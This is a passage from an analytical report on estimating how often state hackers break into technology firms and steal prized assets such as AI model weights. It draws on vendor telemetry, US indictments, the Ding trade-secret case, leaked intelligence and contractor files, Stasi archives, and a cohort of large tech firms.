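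Blind spots can also distort each country's measured share of attacks. China's share of the state attacks Microsoft detected fell from 12% to 8% between its 2020 and 2021 reports. In early 2021 a Chinese group attacked Microsoft Exchange email servers that organisations ran themselves, and Microsoft cited those attacks as an example of activity it could not see well. Part of the fall may therefore reflect gaps in Microsoft's coverage.

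The attacks most relevant to a firm with a prized asset are probably the easiest to miss. Gardiner, Cova and Nagaraja (2014), in *Command & Control*, pointed out that attackers tailor their malware to a particular target, while security companies may prioritize malware by how widespread it is. A tool that appears on only one network may therefore never become a priority.

Vendors also use different names for the same group, and sometimes change them. Microsoft's Nobelium is the group others call Cozy Bear, and Microsoft renamed it Midnight Blizzard in 2023, when it replaced its chemical-element names with weather terms. An analyst who combines reports by name can count the same operation two or three times, or mistake a new name for a new group. This affects totals by country less than totals by group. If CrowdStrike merged FAMOUS CHOLLIMA with the other North Korean groups it tracks, the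 47% could only stay the same or rise, but North Korea's share would not change. How vendors attribute attacks to states is a separate source of error.

Even with consistent names, adding vendors' counts together would risk counting the same operation more than once. CrowdStrike reported that a North Korean group had compromised Axios, a software component that developers download 100 million times a week. Microsoft lists the same compromise in its 2026 report, according to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026).

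Vendors also sell protection against the attacks they describe. CrowdStrike's summary ends with an invitation to try its software, and Microsoft, which sells cloud services, presented the move to the cloud as good news for security. This is a reason to be suspicious of which figures they highlight, though it doesn't show that the figures are false. Some of the figures are not alarming. Google reported that warnings fell by nearly 25% in 2019, and credited its own protections for part of the fall. A vendor may be more reluctant to publish how often attackers get past its product, which is the number most needed to estimate successful intrusions.

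### What telemetry adds

Telemetry is still the only one of these sources that records attempts on a large scale, including blocked ones. Public databases start from disclosed incidents, so they cannot show how many attacks failed for each one that succeeded. Vendors also record attacks regardless of whether the attacker touched personal data or the victim's lawyers considered the loss material. Their records are therefore the best available evidence of how heavily attackers target firms, at least for attacks the sensors can recognise.

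Vendors' data can also show how success varies between attackers. Microsoft found that the North Korean group it called Thallium, which sent deceptive emails in bulk, had a low success rate, while Nobelium did better with a mixture of supply-chain attacks and mass password guessing. An analyst could use such differences to avoid applying one average to every campaign. One company's warning counts can be fairly stable over time. The number of state-attack warnings Google sent from July to September 2019 was within 10% of its totals for the same months in 2017 and 2018.

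### What a vendor would have to publish

To turn these records into a base rate, a vendor would have to publish how many firms it monitored, by sector and year, and count affected firms instead of alerts. It could do this without naming customers. The invented numbers below describe a hypothetical vendor that monitored 2,000 technology firms for a full year and another 600 for half of it, for a total of 2,300 firm-years.

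| Firms in which the vendor saw this at least once | Number | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| A state actor targeted the firm | 230 | 10% |
| A state actor gained a foothold | 46 | 2% |
| A state actor took the prized asset | 5 | 0.2% |

With these figures, an analyst could also calculate that one in five targeted firms was entered and that about one in nine footholds ended in theft. The vendor should also break the figures down by firm size and report how many campaigns were responsible, since a rate based on only a few campaigns is less reliable.

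Comparing a vendor's figures across years would require a stable group of customers and sensors. The vendor could publish a second set of figures for firms that it monitored throughout both years, using only the detection methods available in the first. It would also have to revise old figures as investigators discover intrusions that began in earlier years.

Even then, the rates would apply only to firms that buy security software from that vendor, and the foothold and theft counts would still be minimums. The vendor may also see an intruder copy files without knowing what they contained. Confirming that a state took the prized asset would usually require the victim's help, so the last row of the table would be the hardest to fill in.

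## Indictments and economic espionage prosecutions

Criminal investigators can often obtain the victim's own account of what an intruder copied, which a vendor's sensors can't provide. When American prosecutors charge state hackers, they usually publish the dates of the operation, describe at least some of the victims and list what the hackers took. A grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears the prosecution's evidence, has to approve the charges, but the allegations rarely reach trial because most of the accused stay in their own countries. Charging documents are still among the best public evidence on single cases, but they are a poor guide to how often such cases happen.

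### What an indictment shows about one case

In May 2014 the United States charged five officers in Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* names five companies and a trade union as victims. In 2010 a hacker took pipe design specifications from Westinghouse, which was building nuclear power plants in China. In 2012 hackers took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including cost and production data. Hackers also took emails from Alcoa and the union, a list of computers from U.S. Steel, and the login details of almost every employee at Allegheny Technologies.

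Only Westinghouse clearly lost valuable technology, though SolarWorld may have too. Prosecutors described only footholds at U.S. Steel and Allegheny. Recording six thefts of a prized asset would overstate the number by a factor of three to six.

The charges against APT10, a hacking group working with China's Ministry of State Security, help estimate how often intrusions lead to theft. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a label that security companies give to such groups.) The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* lists at least 15 companies that lost information in a campaign against technology firms. It also mentions more than 25 other technology-related companies whose computers the hackers entered. That gives about 15 thefts in 40 intrusions, or 38%.

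This figure is probably too high for the theft of prized assets. The stolen information was "sensitive", a broad term, and prosecutors have more reason to include a victim that lost data than one that didn't. But hackers may have copied files from some of the other 25 companies without leaving proof.

### Delays and victims per year

The table lists five more Chinese groups. APT41 worked partly through a company called Chengdu 404, according to the Justice Department's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged*. APT40 reported to a provincial MSS office in Hainan, according to the Justice Department's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*. The Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions* links APT31 to another MSS office in Hubei. In March 2025 the Justice Department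 (2025) announced charges over APT27, which Microsoft calls Silk Typhoon, and i-Soon, a contractor whose internal files had leaked a year earlier.

| Group | Alleged activity | Charges made public | Years since first offence | Victims | Victims per year of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 61398 | 2006–2014 | May 2014 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| APT10 | 2006–2018 | December 2018 | 12 | More than 45, in the technology campaign | At least 3.75 |
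| APT41 | About 2014–2020 | September 2020 | 6 | More than 100 | About 17 |
| APT40 | 2011–2018 | July 2021 | 10 | "Dozens" (at least 24) | At least 3.4 |
| APT31 | 2010–2024 | March 2024 | 14 | Dozens of companies, including failed attempts | Unknown |
| i-Soon | 2016–2023 | March 2025 | 9 | No total | Unknown |
| APT27 | 2013–2024 | March 2025 | 12 | No total | Unknown |

The start dates are uncertain. APT41's comes from DW's *US charges Chinese, Malaysian hackers* (2020), which describes operations lasting at least six years. For APT40, ABC News (2021) gives July 2009 as the start, which would lengthen the delay from 10 years to 12. The public may also learn of a charge some time after it is filed. According to Marañon's *Justice Department Charges Four Chinese Nationals Working for Global Intrusion Campaign* (2021), a grand jury indicted the APT40 defendants on 28 May 2021 and the Justice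 Department unsealed the indictment on 16 July. The first APT41 indictment stayed secret for about a year.

The median delay between the first break-in and charges is 10 years. If a state had first broken into an AI developer in 2023, charges would come in 2033 after a delay of that length. The lack of charges over stolen model weights is therefore weak evidence that no state has stolen any. Investigators may also work for years before charges become public. The FBI began investigating APT27 in 2014, according to RTTNews' *US Imposes Sanctions On Chinese Hackers Who Sold Data From Sensitive Networks* (2025), and the hacker Yin Kecheng faced public charges in 2025 for crimes committed between 2013 and 2015.

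For a typical victim, though, the delay is shorter than the table's figures, because a long campaign keeps adding victims. In the PLA case, the thefts from the six named victims began in 2008, 2010 or 2012, so the average delay before charges was 3.3 years, compared with 8 years from the first offence. The quickest case is the hack of the US Treasury between September and December 2024, which prosecutors tied to Yin in seizure documents unsealed in March 2025. The table also leaves out groups that prosecutors have not yet charged, some of which will never face charges. Including those groups would lengthen the average delay.

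The number of victims per year varies more than twentyfold between groups, and much of that variation comes from how prosecutors build a case. They need to show a jury only a few well-documented thefts, and adding a hundred more would make the trial longer without making the case much stronger. The FBI's director said in 2014 that there were "many more victims" of Chinese economic espionage than the six in the PLA indictment. Most of those six had their headquarters in or near Pittsburgh, in the district of the prosecutors who brought the charges.

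Even with an accurate figure for break-ins per group, calculating a base rate would require the number of groups and the number of firms with something they want, and indictments provide neither. If ten groups each broke into 3.75 technology firms a year, and 5,000 firms held something they wanted, the yearly rate would be 37.5 in 5,000, or 0.75%, assuming no firm was broken into more than once. The victims would also have to belong to the same reference class as the 5,000 firms, and often they don't. APT41's victims include universities, think tanks and politicians. i-Soon's listed targets are religious organisations, news outlets, a state legislature and foreign ministries, with no technology firms among them.

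### Targets counted as victims

Officials don't always separate attempts from successes. In the APT31 case, a senior official spoke of more than 10,000 malicious emails "impacting thousands of victims". The more detailed account in the same announcement describes thousands of targets, only some of whom the hackers compromised, and dozens of companies that the group "hacked and attempted to hack". The clearest count of successes is 59 computers that connected to one of the group's servers, though several of those could belong to the same company.

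The same problem came up in August 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) seized internet domains belonging to two Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. Its first announcement described the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA as victims. Two days later, the department reworded the announcement to call them targets, only some of which the hackers had breached (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later*).

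The sworn statement behind the seizure is more precise. It dates a failed attempt to break into NASA to August 2019 and failed attempts on the Senate and a hospital to March 2026, according to The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*. It also describes successful intrusions in September 2024 at three Energy Department laboratories, two health agencies and a manufacturer of security devices. Analysts should take counts from court documents rather than announcements about them.

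### Theft for a government and theft for anyone else

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two trade-secret offences. Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, and it carries up to 15 years in prison. Ordinary trade-secret theft (§ 1832) is stealing one for the benefit of anyone other than the owner, and it carries up to 10 years.

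Section 1831 cases give an incomplete count of state theft because prosecutors often charge state hackers with crimes other than economic espionage. The PLA officers faced 31 counts, of which one was for economic espionage, one for trade-secret theft, and the rest mostly for computer offences and identity theft. The APT40 charges include conspiracy to commit economic espionage. The charges against APT10, APT41 and APT31 don't, although prosecutors accused all three groups of stealing or trying to steal business secrets. A search for section 1831 cases would therefore miss three of these five groups.

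A count of economic espionage prosecutions would also include cases without any hacking. The one most relevant to AI is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and had permission to see confidential information about its AI supercomputers. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he copied files to a personal cloud account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files described Google's AI chips, a networking component and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model. In that period he also discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and in 2023 he founded his own AI company in China.

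Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, about 22 months after the first upload. That gap is much shorter than the 6 to 14 years in the table of hacking groups, probably because the suspect was an employee in California and the evidence was in his employer's own systems. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. FDD's *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026) described the verdict as the first of its kind.

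On 20 August, however, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The seven trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

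The ruling depended partly on timing. As quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Chhabria's ruling concerned what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023. After the verdict, the Justice Department had pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote of helping China build world-class computing power, but he applied in late 2023, after the uploads had ended.

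A list of section 1831 convictions would have included Ding in February 2026 and dropped him in September, and may have to add him again if the government wins its appeal, although the facts of the theft never changed. The acquittal also doesn't settle whether a state was involved, because a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A risk estimate needs only a probability, so an analyst who thought state involvement was 20% likely would add 0.2 to the count of AI secrets stolen for a state. The case adds nothing to the count of state break-ins, because Google had given Ding his access.

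The case still shows the limits of that count. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet the theft went on for almost a year at one of the world's most capable technology companies.

### How a theft becomes a case

A theft leads to an indictment only if someone notices it, investigators identify the people responsible and not just the country, and prosecutors have evidence they can show in court. If the best evidence comes from an intercepted call or an informant inside a foreign agency, the harm from revealing it could outweigh the benefit of bringing charges.

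Prosecutors can legally bring charges without a victim's consent, but they need its records and witnesses. The Justice Department said numerous victims had helped in the APT41 and APT40 investigations. A company that fears lawsuits, bad publicity or trouble for its business in China has reasons not to help. Prosecutors can reduce those fears by leaving the victim unnamed, as they did with the companies in the APT10 case.

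The last stage is policy, because charging a foreign officer whom the police can't arrest is partly a diplomatic act. The PLA charges were the first against state actors for this kind of hacking, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* places them within a wider American effort to stop Chinese industrial espionage. DW linked the APT41 charges to the Trump administration's campaign against Chinese cybercrime at a time of strained relations. Five of the seven groups in the table were already active by the end of 2013, when there had still been no such indictments.

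The share of thefts that lead to charges is the product of the rates at which cases pass each stage. Suppose states carry out 100 thefts and investigators identify the people behind 30. Prosecutors have usable evidence in 10 of those cases, the victim helps in 6 of the 10, and officials approve charges in 3 of the 6. If a new policy led officials to approve all 6, the number of charged cases would double without any change in hacking.

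### The China Initiative and the datasets

In November 2018, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme that gave priority to cases of Chinese economic espionage, and ended it in February 2022. Because the programme changed prosecutors' priorities, a rise in the yearly count of Chinese espionage cases after its launch or a fall after its end is not by itself evidence of a change in spying.

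The break may matter less for hacking. Three of the seven groups in the table faced charges during the initiative's 40 months, and three more in the three years after it ended. But the table is incomplete, omitting, for example, the July 2020 charges against two hackers accused of probing vaccine research. Official totals also mix different kinds of case. According to *US Charges Two Hackers Linked to Chinese Intelligence*, the department's count of 10 China-related cases in 2018 up to late December combined espionage and hacking.

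Researchers have built three well-known datasets that draw on prosecutions. One is a survey of publicly reported Chinese espionage in the United States since 2000, kept by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. It includes hacking and recruited insiders, with both military and commercial targets, but leaves out the many attempts to smuggle controlled technology to China. The survey is useful for finding cases, but an analyst has to separate the hacks on companies from the rest. Because it covers only China, it can't be used to estimate how much of the threat comes from other states.

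The legal scholar Andrew Kim studied defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act. He found that the share with Chinese names rose sharply from 2009, and that defendants with Asian names were less likely than others to be convicted of espionage or another serious crime. He counted defendants rather than thefts, so his data include a theft by three colleagues three times and leave out thefts by unidentified hackers.

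*MIT Technology Review* compiled its own list of China Initiative cases because the Justice Department had not published a complete one. Only a minority of the cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many were against academics accused of hiding links with Chinese institutions, for instance on grant applications, which may be an offence but is not evidence that anyone stole secrets.

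Officials and critics have drawn opposite conclusions from this record. Officials say prosecutions rose because the theft was real and extensive, and that the cases are only a fraction of it. The hacking indictments support this, since several describe a decade or more of intrusions before the first charge. When the department ended the initiative, it said its review had found no sign that prejudice drove the cases, but accepted that the initiative had created a harmful perception.

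Critics answer that investigators who focus on one group will find more offences in that group. They also argue that the pressure to bring cases produced weak ones, and the collapse of several prosecutions of academics supports this claim. Kim's results support it too, although a lower conviction rate could also mean that espionage is harder to prove than ordinary theft.

The two sides are partly describing different problems. If extra investigators uncover 15 real thefts instead of 5, enforcement has made the count both higher and more accurate. If 6 of those 15 cases turn out to involve only undeclared grants, the count is inflated and the real number is 9. Inflation seems to mainly affect cases against people living in the United States, while the hacking indictments probably omit far more intrusions than they wrongly include. To estimate a base rate of state hacking, an analyst should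 therefore exclude the grant and insider cases, treat each hacking indictment as a minimum count of victims for the years it covers, and treat figures for the most recent decade as provisional.

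## Leaked documents from intelligence agencies and their contractors

Leaks of an attacker's own files can reveal intrusions that no victim detected, whereas breach notices, vendor data and indictments all depend on somebody noticing the intrusion. The files sometimes include dates, prices and the amount of data taken. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Leaks are one of the few ways outsiders can check that claim, but they are not a representative sample because they come only from organisations that failed to protect their files.

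### American operations in 2011

In 2013 the Washington Post obtained a secret US intelligence budget from Edward Snowden, a former contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency. US intelligence services carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, nearly three-quarters of them against top-priority targets, according to the Daily Herald's reprint of the Post's story, *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*. RAND cites the figure as a sign of how much states invest in hacking, but leaves out the word "offensive".

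A presidential directive from 2012 defines offensive operations as those meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data, computers or networks. American agencies call break-ins for spying "exploitation". If the 2011 budget used the same definitions, its count of 231 offensive operations excludes most break-ins that resemble stealing a firm's secrets.

The budget's figures for a $652 million project called GENIE are more relevant to espionage. Under GENIE, the NSA put implants (hidden software that gives it control of a machine) into foreign computers, routers and firewalls. It had 21,252 implants available in 2008 and 68,975 in 2011, and expected at least 85,000 by the end of 2013. These are totals at one point in time, so they don't show how many machines the NSA entered each year. The total grew by an average of about 15,900 a year between 2008 and 2011, but the NSA must have placed more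 than that if it also lost some.

The number of victims is also hard to estimate from the number of implants. The NSA preferred to break into network equipment because one device could give access to hundreds or thousands of others. The 2011 total would mean about 6,900 organisations if each had ten implants, or about 690 if each had 100.

GENIE's staff of 1,870 made full use of only 8,448 of the machines, or 12%. A shortage of operators apparently limited American spying, since the NSA had far more footholds than it could exploit. Assuming that every foothold led to theft would therefore overstate the number of thefts, probably by a lot. But the 12% figure may not hold today, because the NSA was already introducing an automated system that could manage millions of implants.

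Neither figure is a rate for technology firms. The hardest and most important targets in the budget were countries such as Iran and North Korea. An NSA spokesman told the Post that the Defense Department does not engage in economic espionage.

### From 600 victims to a yearly rate

A second NSA document, a secret February 2014 map of Chinese intrusions in the United States, is more relevant to the base rate. NBC News published it in 2015. According to TIME, the map shows more than 600 successful attempts to steal corporate and military secrets or data about critical infrastructure. The Washington Times (2015) put the number at nearly 700, which the map described as victims "over the past five years". The map includes only detected intrusions, so its count is a minimum, but the NSA can watch foreign hackers directly and may have seen intrusions that the victims missed.

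The map's 600 over five years comes to 120 a year. Dividing that by the number of organisations that China might have wanted to enter gives an annual rate. The map doesn't include that number, so the table uses four possible values.

| Eligible organisations | Yearly rate if each dot is an intrusion | Yearly rate if each dot is a different organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12% | 18.3% |
| 5,000 | 2.4% | 2.6% |
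| 20,000 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.12% | 0.12% |

The result varies a hundredfold or more depending on the denominator. Using 700 victims instead of 600 would raise the figures in the middle column by only a sixth, so a defensible list of eligible organisations would improve the estimate much more than a more accurate count of victims.

There are two columns of rates because the sources disagree about what the dots mean. TIME describes each dot as one attack, while The Hill's *Secret NSA map reveals China’s successful hacks* describes more than 600 companies and government agencies. If the dots are attacks, some organisations may account for several of them. If they are 600 different organisations out of 1,000, then 60% suffered at least one intrusion in five years, and solving 1 − exp(−5r) = 0.6 gives a yearly rate r of 18.3%. With 20,000 organisations, the two readings give nearly the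 same rate, because few organisations would be hit twice.

The numerator should also count only technology firms. The dots on the map include government agencies and military bases as well as companies such as Google and Lockheed Martin. Dividing all 600 victims by 1,000 technology firms over five years would give an annual rate of 12%, but if only 150 of the victims were technology firms, the rate would be 3%. The Hill counted more than 50 dots in California, many of them around Silicon Valley, which suggests that technology firms made up a modest part of the total. This is weak evidence, because California also has weapons laboratories and military bases, and many technology firms are elsewhere.

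Another leaked NSA document includes a count of the groups doing the hacking, which the indictments lack. According to The Washington Times, the NSA had identified more than 19 military units and six Ministry of State Security units involved in attacks on the United States, and suspected another 31. At 120 victims a year, that is about 4.8 for each of the 25 identified units, or 2.1 if all 56 were active. Both rates fall within the indictments' range of 0.75 to about 17 victims per group per year. This is some evidence that the figures are of the right order of magnitude, but American investigators produced both sets and could have missed the same intrusions.

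The Washington Times describes a leaked slide about Chinese hacking of the Pentagon. The slide lists more than 30,000 incidents, including more than 500 "significant intrusions". An analyst who counted every incident as a serious break-in would overstate the rate about sixtyfold.

### The files of hacking contractors

In February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 570 files from the Shanghai contractor i-Soon on GitHub. In the first days, SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* called their authenticity "still undecided". KrebsOnSecurity's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China’s APT Menace* (2024) reported that experts who then reviewed the files believed they were legitimate, and Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* linked them to known hacking groups. The later American charges against i-Soon staff make forgery very unlikely.

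Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, analysed the leaked i-Soon files in a four-part study, *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024). The study counts 78 listed targets, to which i-Soon gained access over up to two years. That works out to at least 39 a year for i-Soon, a medium-sized company. The list has columns for the size of a file sample, the date i-Soon took it and the kind of access it had, so a completed entry is evidence of a successful theft. i-Soon sent samples to customers, who could then approve the full set or ask for something else. For one telecommunications company in Kazakhstan, the sample alone was 820 gigabytes.

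Few of these targets resemble an AI developer. Government bodies made up 34 of the 78 and telecommunications companies 19, while at most 11 were in science and technology, a category that may include no companies. The countries with the most targets were in Asia. The mix of targets probably reflects who i-Soon's clients were. Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community* cites a count of 120 agreements, of which 66 were with police bodies, 22 with state security offices and one with the military. It also cites research that found no clients above provincial level. A provincial police department has little use for a chip design or a set of model weights, so the absence of such thefts from i-Soon's list is weak evidence about what the Chinese state as a whole steals.

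Some of these operations cost the buyer little. i-Soon charged $55,000 to hack Vietnam's economy ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). That budget falls in OC3 on RAND's scale, the grade for crime syndicates. The operation may have cost more than i-Soon charged, since the company could spread the cost of its tools over many jobs. BfV found 22 products on i-Soon's price lists, at 30,000 to 800,000 yuan each (about €3,500 to €103,000). Even so, a state evidently doesn't need an OC5 budget to break into a foreign ministry.

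Readers of the files have sometimes mistaken targets for victims. KrebsOnSecurity wrote that the documents suggest i-Soon had infiltrated government systems in the United Kingdom, but BfV describes the British list as possible targets for future campaigns. Readers can also miss real victims. An early Associated Press review, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, found no sign of a successful hack of any NATO country, but BfV later found screenshots that point to stolen files from France and the Czech Republic. A careful count would put each entry into one of three groups: names on a wish list, networks where i-Soon recorded access, and networks from which it had a sample of data.

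Some of the files are sales material, which an analyst should trust less than the lists i-Soon used to manage its work. i-Soon claimed in a presentation to have hacking teams of more than 70 people, but it had an obvious reason to look large. SpaceWar reported that i-Soon admitted in private records that it had lost access to some of the data it had taken from government agencies in Myanmar and South Korea. BfV also found that i-Soon hacked on its own initiative and tried to sell the results, including material about NATO's secretary general that clients didn't want. The list therefore includes some data that i-Soon hoped to sell as well as data the state had ordered.

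Estimating a state's total from one contractor's activity requires knowing how many contractors the state uses. BfV describes a competitive industry with many suppliers for agencies to choose from, and concludes that a large number of successful attacks worldwide are very likely still undetected. That seems right, but BfV doesn't give the number of contractors. Twenty contractors working at i-Soon's pace would add 780 targets a year, and 200 would add 7,800. These totals would count an organisation more than once if several contractors had entered it, and would exclude hacking by the state's own officers.

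The Vulkan files, which a group of news organisations published in 2023, came from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow contractor that worked for Russian military and intelligence agencies. They mainly describe software the company was developing, so they are better evidence of the capabilities Russia wanted than of how many firms it broke into.

In late 2025 someone leaked more than 12,000 documents from Knownsec, a Chinese security company best known abroad for a search engine that finds devices connected to the internet. According to Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked*, the documents include a spreadsheet of 80 entities from which Knownsec had collected data. These 80 can't simply be added to i-Soon's 78, because Knownsec seems to have taken some of the data from servers that their owners had left unprotected. Such servers can expose valuable information, such as 95 gigabytes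 of Indian immigration records, without anyone breaking in. Risky Bulletin called the leak "rather benign" compared with i-Soon's.

The Knownsec files are also harder to check. GitHub no longer hosts them, and few people downloaded them in time. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026) relies on images of 65 documents, while KELA's *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak* covers the full set but still uses the word "alleged". The newest documents date from 2023, about two years before the leak appeared. Such leaks may become rarer, because China responded to the i-Soon affair by making data about government contracts a state secret.

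### The Stasi's record of industrial espionage

The files of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, come close to a complete record. The agency kept a database of the information its sources gathered abroad, and the part for 1970 to 1989 survived the fall of the regime by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) used it to measure the value of industrial espionage. The surviving part contains 189,725 items, or about 9,500 a year, each with the date of receipt, the source's code name and keywords describing the content.

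The study used the keywords to assign items to industries. It then measured each industry's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital, in East and West Germany. If stolen information helped, East German industries that received more of it should then have narrowed the productivity gap with their West German counterparts. The analysis controlled for each country's own research and for how far behind each East German industry had started.

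A correlation could still be misleading if the Stasi sent more spies to industries that were about to improve anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson ran two further tests. One used only information from informants already in place at the start of the period, and the other used the sudden loss of certain informants. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the main analysis. Finally, they compared West Germany with other developed countries and found that Stasi information had no effect there, as expected.

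The published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), estimates that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) reports the same result in the other direction, with espionage raising productivity by about 15%, worth roughly €10 billion a year. The 2017 draft estimated a much smaller effect. Without the spying, the productivity gap of 189% would have been 6.3 percentage points wider, which makes relative productivity roughly 2% lower. Even with a nearly complete record of what the spies delivered, the estimated benefit depends heavily on the method.

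The historian Kristie Macrakis, who also worked from Stasi files, judged the programme a failure because secrecy stifled East Germany's own research. Glitz and Meyersson agree that spying displaced some of that research but find that the gains were larger.

Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality items. The number of thefts is therefore a poor measure of harm, because one important document can be worth more than thousands of others.

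The archive doesn't provide a base rate, because the study sorts items by industry and not by the firm that lost them. To calculate one, a researcher would have to match code names to employers. Some matches are already public. Peter Köhler, for example, worked for Texas Instruments and spied under the name "Schulze". If the matches showed informants passing on secrets from 60 of 2,000 West German technology firms in a typical year, the annual rate would be 3%.

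Even that rate would describe human spies rather than hackers. The Stasi relied on mid-ranking engineers and other employees who already had access, and could recruit them in a neighbouring country with the same language. A hacker has to get in from outside, but can then copy far more than an employee could carry and can work on many firms at once. East Germany also faced a trade embargo and had few legal ways to obtain Western technology, so it may have relied on theft unusually heavily. The finding about a few valuable items probably applies to hacking too, but the number of items per year and their economic value probably don't.

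## Published intrusions at large technology firms

Indictments and leaked files start with the attacker, so they never list the firms that escaped. An analyst can include those firms by first choosing a group of firms by a rule that ignores breaches, then searching each firm's record for intrusions. Statisticians call a group fixed in advance a cohort.

### Choosing the firms before the breaches

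PwC's *Global Top 100 companies by market capitalisation* (2020) ranks the world's most valuable listed companies at 31 March 2020 and assigns each to a sector. Twenty are in technology, the smallest worth $91 billion: Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent), Facebook (now Meta), Tencent, TSMC, Samsung Electronics, Intel, Cisco, Nvidia, Adobe, Oracle, SAP, Salesforce, ASML, Prosus, IBM, Broadcom, Texas Instruments and Tata Consultancy Services.

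The list omits Amazon and Alibaba because the classification scheme puts them in consumer services, even though both sell cloud computing. It also omits private companies. It includes Prosus, which is mainly an investor in other technology companies and may own little that a state would want to copy. An analyst could fix these problems with a different rule, such as adding every firm with a large cloud business, but would have to choose the rule before looking at any breaches. Dropping Prosus afterwards because it had no breaches would bias the rate upward.

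Following the 20 firms from 1 April 2020 to 31 March 2025 gives 100 firm-years. The period ends then, rather than in late 2026, to allow about 18 months for late disclosures. Each state intrusion counts once, on the date it was discovered, because its start date is often unknown.

The count below comes from a partial search, mainly of an official review of Microsoft and accounts of the SolarWinds operation. A full search would cover each firm's filings, breach notices, indictments, vendor reports and press coverage. A blank for any other firm means only that its records were not searched.

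### Five intrusions at two firms

In the SolarWinds operation, Russian intelligence reached about 18,000 organisations through a tampered software update. Estimates of how many it then chose for further intrusion range from about 100 to more than 200. Microsoft and Cisco were among those chosen, so the hackers gained at least a foothold in each. The operation ran for about 14 months before anyone detected it, but the hackers had less time than that inside any one customer because they first had to break into SolarWinds.

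Storm-0558, a hacking group tied to the Chinese government, carried out the next two intrusions. The main source is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents. Between April and August 2021 the group had access to Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer's account. In 2023 it used a stolen signing key to read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. A signing key lets its holder issue the digital passes that an email server accepts as proof that a user has logged in. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked those passes, the stolen key could open almost any mailbox in Microsoft's hosted email service. The review describes signing keys as a cloud provider's crown jewels, so this clearly counts as "asset taken".

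Microsoft discovered the theft only after the US State Department, one of its customers, noticed unusual access to its own mailboxes on 15 June 2023 and contacted the company the next day. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the department could see the activity because it had paid for a premium logging service and written its own alert rule. Few, if any, of the other victims had the same logs. If the department had bought a cheaper licence, the theft of one of Microsoft's most valuable secrets might still be missing from the count.

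The dwell time depends on whether it is measured from the first mailbox access or from the theft of the key. The first known access to a mailbox was on 15 May, a month before discovery. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the access may have begun earlier, because Microsoft had based its date on a standard 30 days of logs. Microsoft created the key in 2016 and, when the review appeared, still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained it. They had it for about two years before anyone noticed if they took it during the 2021 intrusion, or about seven if they took it soon after Microsoft created it. With the earlier theft date, a cohort that dated events by the theft would leave this event out.

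In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another intrusion, by Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds operation. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not investigate this case but noted that the hackers had gained access to highly sensitive corporate email accounts, source code repositories and internal systems. Access to the repositories is enough to count the case as "asset reached", though it does not by itself show that the hackers copied the code.

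| Firm | Intrusion | Date | Level of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | SolarWinds operation | Discovered 2020 | Foothold |
| Cisco | SolarWinds operation | Discovered 2020 | Foothold |
| Microsoft | Storm-0558 in the corporate network | April to August 2021 | Foothold |
| Microsoft | Storm-0558's use of the stolen key | Discovered June 2023 | Asset taken |
| Microsoft | Midnight Blizzard | Disclosed January 2024 | Asset reached |
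| The other 18 firms | Records not yet searched | | Unknown |

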